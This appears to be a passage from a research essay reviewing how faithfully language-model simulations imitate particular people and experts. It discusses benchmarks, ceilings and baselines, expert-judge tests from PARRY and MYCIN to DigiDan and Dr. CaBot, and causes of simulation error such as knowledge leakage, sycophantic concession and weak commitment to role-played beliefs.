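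Dividing raw agreement by the test–retest ceiling adjusts for people's inconsistency. Park and colleagues' simulations, built from interviews and surveys, scored 72.8% against a ceiling of 79.5%, a ratio of 92%. Always picking the most common answer scored 59.3%, which is already 75% of the ceiling, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds.

The *gain over the generic baseline* corrects for this. The generic baseline is the same model answering without being told whom to simulate, and the gain is the simulation's score minus the baseline's. To take account of the ceiling as well, a tester can calculate how much of the possible gain the simulation achieved:

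(simulation − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The simulations built from interviews and surveys achieved 67% of the possible gain over a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and those built from demographic facts achieved 5%. But the demographic simulations reach 76% of the ceiling, so the choice of measure can make a simulation that barely beats the baseline look good.

A simulation can score above the ceiling. Suppose a judge gives her settled view on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer the other 10%. Her answers on two attempts will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always gave her settled view would match each attempt 90% of the time. This helps explain how Hoffman's formula could predict a judge's ratings better than the judge's own second attempt did.

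*Correlation across people* measures whether the simulations put people in the right order on a given question. It can be zero even when raw agreement is high. For example, if half of a group answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 6, simulations that all answer 5 score 0.92 for accuracy but don't distinguish the two halves. A researcher with only one expert to simulate can check for this problem by also simulating a few of the expert's colleagues and testing whether each simulation matches its own target better than it matches the others.

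Correlation *across questions*, calculated separately for each person, is a much easier test, because a model can do well on it by predicting which statements most people agree with.

### The 85% figure

The 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues reported that simulations built from interviews scored 85% on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when retested, and that simulations built from demographics alone reached about 70% on the same measure. In the current version of the study, the same calculation gives 87% for interviews and 76% for demographics. *Identity from the Outside* calls the 2024 result the strongest evidence available on fidelity to a particular person, but adds that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires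 and tasks.

Other researchers could not examine the interviews, so they could not tell how much the transcripts revealed about the survey answers. In the current version, Park and colleagues partly address this concern by removing survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

### The Funhouse Mirrors study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, who had each already answered about 500 questions on their personality, thinking and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The researchers registered the studies and outcomes in advance. They then gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each person's earlier answers in its prompt and asked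 it the new questions.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (generic baseline) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The generic baseline nearly matched the simulation's accuracy of 0.748, and the difference between using the full record and using demographics alone was not statistically significant. The extra answers in the full record raised the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is weak and roughly equal to the correlation between height and intelligence.

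Peng and colleagues give an example in which correlation improves while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Simulations with the full record answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one but correctly show which person feels less in control. So a simulation might correctly show which of two advisers is keener on a plan and still be wrong about whether either would approve it.

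The results were weak with every model tested. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. Part of the reason seems to be that even 500 answers contain only limited information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question. A conventional machine-learning program had the same records and could also learn from up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, but its correlation was still below 0.29.

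The study found five ways in which the simulations distorted people:

- Insufficient individuation: the simulations were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the generic baseline's answers than to those of the people they simulated.
- Stereotyping: they leaned on demographics. Simulations with the full record answered more like those with only demographic facts than like the real people. A news release for the study's 2026 publication in the journal *Science Advances*, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.
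- Representation bias: they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: they were more likely than the participants to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: they knew too much and made too few mistakes. On questions with correct answers, for instance, they tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not.

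An exception to the simulations' hyper-rationality involved the human tendency to stick with a preselected option. The simulations did not show this tendency in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the classic result was in GPT-4.1's training data. A tester who used only famous experiments would have wrongly concluded that the simulations shared this human weakness.

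Newer evidence suggests that some of these problems are shrinking. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, several of them similar to those above, with Claude Opus 5.5. Adding interviews and surveys to demographic simulations reduced seven of the distortions by about half, including a 57% reduction in the missing variation between people. It did not reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality.

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Park and colleagues found large gains on questions about politics, religion and family, which were close to the subjects of the interviews, but none in economic games. Peng and colleagues asked mostly about things the original questionnaire had not covered. Rich material seems to help most when the new question is close to it. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that a researcher's earlier papers helped little with a new topic.

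### From ordinary people to experts

The participants in both studies were ordinary members of the public, and a simulation of a well-known expert could be better or worse than a simulation of them. The model's training data probably includes the expert's work, and a builder can add essays and interviews on the subjects users want to ask about. Someone who has defended a position in print for thirty years may also answer questions about it more consistently than a survey participant answers questions about online privacy.

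People usually consult an expert about questions that the expert's record does not settle. A simulated expert can fall back on the standard view of the expert's school of thought. For example, a simulated utilitarian philosopher could answer every question as a typical utilitarian would and agree with the real philosopher most of the time. But it would be wrong wherever the philosopher disagrees with other utilitarians, and those disagreements may be the reason for consulting this philosopher in particular. Hyper-rationality could also cause errors, since a model may draw on literature the expert has never read or avoid a mistake the expert reliably makes.

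### Votes in the European Parliament

Elected officials are closer to experts because they leave a public record of decisions under their own names. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tried to predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. Their best results came from Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data ended before the first vote. The prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. It also included speeches for and against the proposal, with names and parties removed.

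The model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. This measure reflects both how many votes of each kind the model found and how often its predictions of that kind were right. Predicting a vote in favour every time scored 0.666, because about 77% of the votes were in favour. The generic baseline, in which the model had no member to simulate, came close to this rule by supporting all but four of the proposals. Telling the model whom to simulate therefore made a real difference to its predictions.

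Most of that difference probably came from party politics. A member's national party was the strongest predictor of their simulated vote. A longer biography based on the member's Wikipedia article lowered the score slightly, to 0.779. In a version of the test without written reasoning, replacing the speeches with ones that argued the opposite side lowered the score only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model seems to have relied much more on who was voting than on the arguments in the speeches.

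The model also predicted the majority position of each political group 86% of the time. It did best for centre-left and progressive groups and worst for those at the edges of the political spectrum, and it almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues concluded that, for the groups the model predicted well, most of the mistakes concerned members who voted against their group. Those votes are the best evidence of a member's own judgment. The simulated members broke with their groups about as often as real ones, but this doesn't show that the model can predict which members will do so.

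A tougher baseline would assume that everyone follows the party line. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) makes a similar comparison for citizens. Volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models fine-tuned on some of these choices predicted others better than a rule that assumes each person always prefers the policies of the candidate on their side. So a model can learn something about a person's politics beyond left and right, at least if it has that person's earlier choices. In the European study, the prompts for members contained no earlier votes.

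Newer models might well predict the European votes better, but rerunning the test on the same 47 proposals would prove little, because the results may be in those models' training data. Parliaments also rarely vote twice on the same question, so we can't use test–retest consistency to estimate how much better a simulation could get.

### Predicting a committee is not predicting its members

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest scores for simulated policymakers. Its system uses GPT-4o to imitate the Federal Open Market Committee. One agent reads market prices, a second drafts three policy options, and three "members" debate the options and vote. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the committee's 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%).

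That score is not evidence that the simulated members resemble real ones. The researchers sorted past committee members into three types, Regional Pragmatists, Academic Balancers and Central Policymakers, and gave each type one agent, so no agent represents a particular person. They marked an agent's vote as correct if it matched the decision of the whole committee. In September 2024 the committee cut rates by half a percentage point, and Michelle Bowman, one of the Fed's governors, voted against because she wanted a quarter-point cut. An agent that voted as she did would have been marked wrong.

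Even a system that simulated named members could predict the committee's decision correctly while getting individual votes wrong. If two members vote to hold rates and a third votes to cut, the committee holds. A simulation that assigns the vote to cut to the wrong person still predicts the hold, but it gets two of the three members' votes wrong.

There are also easier explanations for the score. The system's inputs included the odds that financial markets gave to each possible decision, in figures from two days before the meeting, when traders have often worked out what the committee will do. They also included the committee members' own published forecasts for interest rates. And the sample is small enough that the best version beat the basic one by a single meeting. Going by the Fed's published decisions, someone who predicted that the committee would move in the same direction as last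 time would have been right at 12 of the 16 meetings. (Helm and Dassori's simulations of named policymakers did worse than a similar rule.)

GPT-4o may also have read about some of the meetings during training and remembered what was decided. Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from the data available at the time, and that the agents did better than models relying on what they had learned in training. But a prompt full of details about a particular month could also help a model remember what happened in it. The system got every decision right in a further test on meetings from 2018, but these took place years before GPT-4o existed, so the perfect score could come from either forecasting or recall.

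## Can people who know the expert tell the difference?

Researchers can check a simulated vote against the real one, but much of what people want from an expert, such as an objection to an argument or an opinion on a puzzling case, has no record to check against. So researchers ask people who know the expert, or the expert's field, to judge the simulation's answers. They usually hide which answers came from the machine, because raters may judge a machine more harshly or more generously than a person. These ratings can cover reasons as well as conclusions, but what they measure depends on the question researchers ask. Two tests from the 1970s asked very different questions.

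### PARRY and MYCIN

PARRY was a Stanford University program that imitated a patient with paranoia. It searched each sentence the interviewer typed for signs of hostility, adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from lists its programmers had written. In a test described in *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, not knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which "patient" was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right, as were 32 (48%) of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question. Both groups did about as well as guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

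This looks like a success for PARRY, although Colby and Hilf conceded that it would fail if the judges did the interviewing themselves. Their next experiment was more damaging. For *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), they made a version of PARRY that replied at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a real patient's, 34 (49%) identified the program. If judges could not detect a program that ignored the questions, their failure to detect the normal version was poor evidence that it was a good imitation. (Perhaps they expected a disturbed patient to give irrelevant replies.)

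Other psychiatrists rated the transcripts on twelve dimensions. They judged PARRY angrier and more suspicious than the patients and worse at understanding language, and its average rating for delusions was about half theirs (1.51 against 3.06). The random version scored worse than the normal one on thought disorder and bizarreness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges to pick out the machine was too coarse a test, and that separate ratings were more useful because the builder could use them to see what to fix.

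MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave it summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases, written as things stood before anyone had identified the organism responsible. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions each wrote their own recommendation for every case, then marked the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. All the prescriptions were in a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that a program had written any of them.

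The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains why they hid its identity. In two earlier studies, the evaluators knew they were judging a program and approved about 75% of its advice. The developers were disappointed and suspected that the evaluators were holding MYCIN to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. They also didn't know how much approval a human expert would get. The blinded test suggested that 75% was more than most experts could expect. Two evaluators judging the same prescription agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59% of the time. Since they accepted just over half of all prescriptions, two evaluators answering at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

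The student's low score shows that the MYCIN judges could recognise poor advice, whereas the PARRY judges apparently couldn't identify the program. But the MYCIN test measured only whether specialists would accept a conclusion, not the reasoning behind it or whether MYCIN agreed with any particular specialist. The developers had not meant MYCIN to solve problems the way people do. When experts disagree this much, a program can score well with a panel and still often differ from each of its members.

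### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes a model that imitated one person, rather than a type of patient as PARRY did. That person was Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, belief and free will. In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions about themes in his work, and the researchers collected four answers to each question from the model, which they called DigiDan. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. They cut the model's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's and standardised the punctuation.

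The judges saw all five answers to a question, picked the one they thought was Dennett's, and rated each from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). They included 25 experts on Dennett, most of whom had read over 1,000 pages of his work, and 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, 45% of whom had a PhD in philosophy. Another 98 judges were members of the public with university degrees. Most of them had never heard of Dennett, so this group instead looked for the answer by an "actual human philosopher" and rated how much each answer sounded like one.

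| Judges | Picked Dennett's answer | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, DigiDan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Members of the public | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Guessing would score 20%, and the general public did not score significantly better. The researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80%. An expert could score 51% by recognising Dennett's answer only about 39% of the time and guessing on the rest.

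Some of that recognition came from a superficial clue. The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor (80% and 76%). Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan almost always used their surnames. Without those two questions, the experts' score falls to 44%.

On the other hand, the format favoured the model. It answered each question four times, and only one of those answers had to seem more like Dennett's than his real answer did. Someone who asks a simulation a question usually gets only one answer, and nine of DigiDan's 40 answers were not chosen by any expert. The ratings are therefore more informative than the 51%. On average, the experts rated DigiDan's answers between "a little" and "somewhat" like what Dennett might say, well below their ratings of his own answers.

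The worst answers also show why the judges need to know the person. Two of them might pass as the work of some philosopher, but not as Dennett's. In one, DigiDan called consciousness one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts rated it 1.20 on average, but the general public rated it 3.59, higher than the public's average for Dennett's real answers. The other answer doubted that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating an animal well to treating a stone well. The experts rated that 1.20 too, and the public rated it 2.18.

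All the answers were under 150 words, and the judges could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that in a real conversation the expert judges would have reliably told the model from the person. GPT-3 is old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The judges' mistakes are still instructive because they depend on the design of the test as well as on the model.

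### Dennett's record and Dennett's opinion

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of DigiDan's answers than chose Dennett's. One of these questions asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, and whether a chess computer differs in any important way from a human. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a DigiDan answer stating that some robots already have beliefs and citing the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Eight chose another of DigiDan's answers.

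Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, argues that the experts had good reason to prefer the machine's answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for the view that to have beliefs is simply to be something whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs to it. On this view, a chess computer has beliefs, because the best way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots in that period. He became much more sceptical about AI late in his career, but this scepticism takes up only a small part of his writing. DigiDan's answer was therefore arguably truer to Dennett's work as a whole than his own.

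Schwitzgebel concludes that a replica is a snapshot of what a person has produced, or an average of it. If it is an average, a view someone defended for twenty years will tend to outweigh one they reached last spring. That might suit a student who wants to know what Dennett argued in his books, but not someone who wants to know his latest views. A reader of the post suggested giving recent writing more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small body of text could produce strange or unstable results.

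Another possible explanation, which the post does not discuss, is that Dennett left out part of his view rather than abandoned it. In July 2022 he told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, and wrote that he still insisted that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. If so, the experts were right that something was missing. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now ask him. On either explanation, a single short answer is an imperfect standard for judging a simulation, even when the expert wrote it sincerely.

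Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, describes a tradeoff between fidelity and novelty. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote, and one with too much novelty would give random or generic answers. Sharma compares this to a restaurant recommender, which should suggest places you haven't tried that resemble the ones you like. The comparison can help a builder decide how far a model may go beyond the text. But the tradeoff exists only if fidelity means closeness to the existing record. If Dennett did change his mind, a simulation that had reached his new view before he published it would have been both more novel and more faithful to him.

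Aaron Zimmerman, responding to the post, suggested that Dennett changed his mind by thinking further, and that an AI would need to question itself to do the same. GPT-3 had no separate step for doing this before it answered. Current models can reason at length first, but they may not reach the conclusions a particular philosopher would.

### Friends and strangers

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the judges know the person. A volunteer gave them 72,652 private messages from about ten years, which they used to build five simulations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One was fine-tuned on the messages, two looked up relevant messages or memories when answering, and two combined fine-tuning with one of those lookup methods. The judges ranked the volunteer's real reply and the five simulated ones by how likely each was to come from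 the volunteer. Half of the 60 prompts were everyday chat, and half were about opinions and preferences.

Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and they ranked the real reply first more often than any simulated one. The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer. They ranked some simulations first at least as often as the real reply, and one simulation did significantly better than the volunteer. Like the members of the public who could not pick out Dennett, the strangers could judge whether a reply sounded human but not whether it sounded like the person being simulated.

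Among the friends, the combined simulations did best and those without fine-tuning did worst. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. In one example, the researchers asked what films or shows the volunteer liked. The fine-tuned model's reply was short and casual, naming mysteries and sci-fi and ending with the same question. The reply from the model that looked up messages was less personal and named action and fantasy, with *The Lord of the Rings* as an example. A judge who focuses on whether a reply sounds like the volunteer might prefer the first without noticing that the two replies give different tastes.

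The division of labour is plausible, but the study covers only one person, a dozen judges and a small model, and a larger model might not need fine-tuning to pick up someone's tone. The opinions were also ones like a preference for big cities, which can be looked up in a past message, whereas an expert's judgment on a new problem often can't be found that way.

Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the best kind of simulation could use. Its replies overlapped more with the volunteer's own words as the history grew to about eight years, then the overlap levelled off and fell slightly. Guo and colleagues suggest that older messages may be out of date. That would be a milder version of the problem with Dennett's robots.

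### The expert as judge

Experts know their own views best, so one test is to ask them. Sankalpa Ghose built a chatbot of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his writing on animals and global poverty, and released it with Singer's approval. Ghose's essay *Is that what I think like?* quotes Singer's comments on an earlier version. Singer called its answers good and "accurate with regard to my views", but thought his own writing was "more direct and straightforward". He also objected to the word "delves", which he never uses. Ghose changed the chatbot's instructions to match.

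Matti Häyry, a philosopher who knows Singer personally, interviewed the released version. He found the experience "almost authentic" but thought the chatbot avoided confrontation more than Singer does. Singer agreed, adding that "there is nothing it gets really wrong". Ghose replied that he had deliberately instructed the chatbot to be friendly and that he thinks of it as a portrait of Singer's public persona. Friendliness is a reasonable choice for a chatbot meant to introduce Singer's ideas to the public, but a bad one for a philosopher who wants Singer's criticism of a draft, because a simulation that softens its disagreement may also understate how serious an objection is.

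Singer's verdict is valuable because he can detect misstatements of his position that his readers would miss. But he helped to develop the chatbot, and he knew which answers came from it. He also judged whether the answers were acceptable, not whether he would have given them, so what the MYCIN evaluation called an "acceptable alternative" would pass. Singer might also have found little "really wrong" with a language model that answered as a typical utilitarian, so it would have helped to mix in such answers without telling him. He could also have written his own answers first, as Dennett did, but this takes more of the expert's time, which a simulation is supposed to save.

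### When good form misleads the judges

Some simulations imitate a type of expert instead of a named one, and tests of these show how much presentation can influence even a qualified judge. Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case discussions in which an invited physician reasons through a difficult case for an audience of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system built to write such discussions. It uses a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3, finds two similar cases among more than 6,000 to serve as examples, and searches over 1.6 million abstracts for evidence.

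Five physicians read discussions of 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the original physician for each case, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials (26%). Physicians who saw no difference would have been right about half the time, so the low score suggests that they did see a difference but misread it, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish the two. One physician thought that CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and that the real physician's had "AI speech patterns".

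The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher on overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging they were. Annotators have likewise preferred simulated justices' questions to the real ones. The physicians may have assumed that the better discussion was the human one. If judges tend to reason this way, a simulation can pass for the expert by being better than the expert, which is useful for diagnosis but makes the judges' guesses a poor measure of likeness.

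The threshold for success can also mislead. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports of rare diseases, 32 clinicians each compare five pairs of reports, one generated and one published. The measure of success is how many clinicians identify the generated report in at most three pairs. *MedCaseAgent* acknowledges that a clinician who guessed would meet this threshold 81.25% of the time. Even a clinician who could spot the generated report 70% of the time would meet it nearly half the time. Many clinicians meeting the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that the reports are hard to tell apart.

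A closer reading can reverse a first impression. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for prospective members of the body that settles disputes over public contracts in Poland. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a set of facts and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official examiners graded the models' judgments, and so did another model, GPT-4o, which was given the same criteria and the correct legal analysis.

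| Model | Use of legal provisions (of 30) | Language and style (of 10) | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

At first glance the judgments impressed the examiners too. GPT-4.1's looked almost like a professional ruling, but the examiners commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They found that it had invented a legal problem that was not in the case and supported its reasoning with irrelevant rulings. Across the three judgments, the models misapplied provisions and cited some that do not exist. GPT-4o still gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions.

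These models date from 2025, so newer ones might well pass. The examiners also seem to have known that they were grading AI, which MYCIN's developers suspected made evaluators stricter. But citing a non-existent article is an error whether a person or a model does it. The more lasting lesson is that the result may depend on how closely the judges read. If the examiners had only skimmed the judgments and guessed whether a person had written them, GPT-4.1 might have done very well.

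### "Which is real?" and "Is this what they would conclude?"

Dennett's other difficult question illustrates the same point with a named expert. The question was whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett answered yes, because we can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive. Eight experts chose his answer. Eleven chose the most popular answer, in which DigiDan called the question huge and complex and said that there are different types of freedom, such as the absence of physical constraint. Philosophers who think that free will is compatible with determinism, as Dennett did, often begin this way. But DigiDan's answer doesn't include Dennett's conclusion that we have free will or his reason for it.

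Asking which answer is real can also penalise a simulation that gets the substance right. Even if DigiDan had assessed Chalmers's work exactly as Dennett did, an expert could still have recognised its answer as the fake because it said "Chalmers" instead of "Dave".

The researchers could instead have asked the experts whether Dennett would reach a given conclusion, and whether he would reach it for the reasons given. The evasive answer about free will would have failed on both questions, and the surname would not have mattered. The two questions need separate ratings because an answer can pass one and fail the other. In October 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed CaBot's discussion of a case beside one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a noted diagnostician. Caruso reports in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that the two reached comparable diagnoses but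 reasoned through the case differently. A comparable diagnosis is good enough for a second opinion on a patient, but someone using CaBot to learn how Dhaliwal thinks would get his reasoning wrong.

This question is harder for raters than guessing which text is real, which takes only an impression and has an answer the researchers know. To judge whether Dennett would reach a conclusion, raters have to work out what his views imply, and they may disagree as often as the MYCIN evaluators did. Several raters should therefore judge each answer, and their agreement gives some idea of how high a simulation could score. Raters also know the expert's views mostly from published work. Eleven experts on Dennett expected him to say that some robots have beliefs, so a panel asked what he would conclude could have marked the simulation's answer right and Dennett's own answer wrong.

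## Why do simulations depart from the person?

Simulations get experts wrong for at least four reasons. The model's own knowledge and habits affect its answers, it may play the role without keeping to the expert's beliefs, the public record is incomplete, and the model exaggerates whatever the expert is best known for. Each cause needs a different check, and better models will not fix all of them.

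### The model's own knowledge and habits

To simulate someone, a model has to leave out most of what it knows. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), which is about simulating schoolchildren for teachers to practise on, calls this problem the *competence paradox*. A capable model struggles to play somebody less knowledgeable because its knowledge affects everything it writes. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers find these simulated pupils too attentive and their language too sophisticated.

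Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 practice conversations, each with at least one reply that didn't fit the pupil's profile. In a subtraction exercise, 67% of these replies leaked, meaning they used knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have. The researchers then put some of the same questions to the models again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original replies, went wrong 62% of the time when given the question alone and 88% when given the earlier conversation first. These rates overstate how often it leaks in general, because it had already failed in all of these cases. More capable models generally leaked less, but giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it leak slightly more in conversation. A tester should therefore ask some questions alone and repeat them after a long exchange.

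A model imitating another model is a closer parallel to imitating one individual, and the tester can get the imitated model's own answer to any question. In 2026 an independent researcher asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to answer as older models would, without reasoning in writing first. On 105 multiple-choice maths questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong option 24 times when answering normally and 52 times when the prompt told it to consider GPT-4o's likely mistakes.

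The newer models could imitate a lower level of ability, but not the particular errors of the model they were told to imitate. When the researcher changed only the name of the older model in the prompt, GPT-5.4 kept its answer on 93% of the questions where the two older models had given different answers, and Opus did so on 97%. GPT-5.4 had even learned GPT-4o's scores on well-known tests, but knowledge of someone's overall ability evidently doesn't let a model predict which questions they will get wrong.

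A one-day experiment on just a few models suggests that asking a model to "answer as this economist" might produce only the answers of a typical economist of the same school. A tester can check for this by swapping in the name and documents of a colleague who disagrees with the expert. If the answers stay the same, the simulation isn't using what is particular to either person.

The analogy with people is imperfect. People should be easier to imitate in two respects. A model simulating an expert usually has the expert's writings, while the newer models had no samples of the older models' answers. An expert's unusual conclusions also often follow from views they have defended in print, whereas a slip in arithmetic may have no explanation that another model could learn. But an older model stays fixed and can answer thousands of questions, while an expert changes and has little time.

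Samples help some models pass for others. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), nine models tried to pass for one another, with the target model as judge. Claude Opus 4.6 could easily detect Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of it, but could barely do so when Gemini had questioned a copy of Claude beforehand. For some other pairs, questioning the target first made the imitation worse, possibly because the imitator exaggerated quirks from that one conversation. However, the judges often asked about identity and style, so passing doesn't show that the imitator would make the same mistakes as its target.

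A model's habits can leak too, especially its readiness to accept correction. Suppose a pupil says that 182 − 125 is 63, because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. She should change her answer when a teacher explains borrowing, but not necessarily when the teacher explains something irrelevant or only says "try again". Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a score:

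S = T − (M + G) / 2,

where T is how often the simulated pupil switches to the right answer after feedback on the real misunderstanding, M is how often it does so after feedback on a different one, and G is how often it does so after being told only that it is wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, so S = 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. All seven models tested scored close to zero.

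The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misunderstanding behind it, which made the test harder than it would be for a simulation that can draw on an expert's writings. The design still works well for testing simulated experts. A tester could give a simulated philosopher an objection to her actual argument, an objection to an argument she never made, and a statement that she is wrong, with no reasons given. If the simulation concedes equally often in all three cases, it is a poor guide to what would change her mind.

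### Playing the role without the beliefs

A simulation can state a view confidently but abandon it when first challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this with ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. People from the past are useful here because they held beliefs we now know are false. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

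The researchers gave models these roles at four depths:

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- The prompt instead contained up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the first person, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character, and the descriptive prompt stayed in place.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview over its own usual ones. It then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

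To test whether the model treated the character's beliefs as true, the researchers used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a statement. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on 300 answers raised the scores for false beliefs from the character's period by only 0.05, even though the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Open Character Training raised them by 0.12.

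The researchers also had the character state a period belief and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama maintained false period beliefs 14% of the time. In most other cases, it withdrew or softened them. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the simulated Darwin asserts that the aether exists, then says he is "no physicist" and should not have sounded so certain.

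The real Darwin was cautious, so that reply is not obviously out of character. But caution alone doesn't explain why the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the claims that were accepted in their time and are true today. The model's modern knowledge seems to have made it more willing to give up the claims that were accepted then but are false today.

After Open Character Training, Llama defended false period beliefs 62% of the time. It also defended 13.5% of the claims that the character would have rejected, compared with 0.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. So some of the extra commitment was stubbornness, which is a fault in a simulation of someone who responds to arguments.

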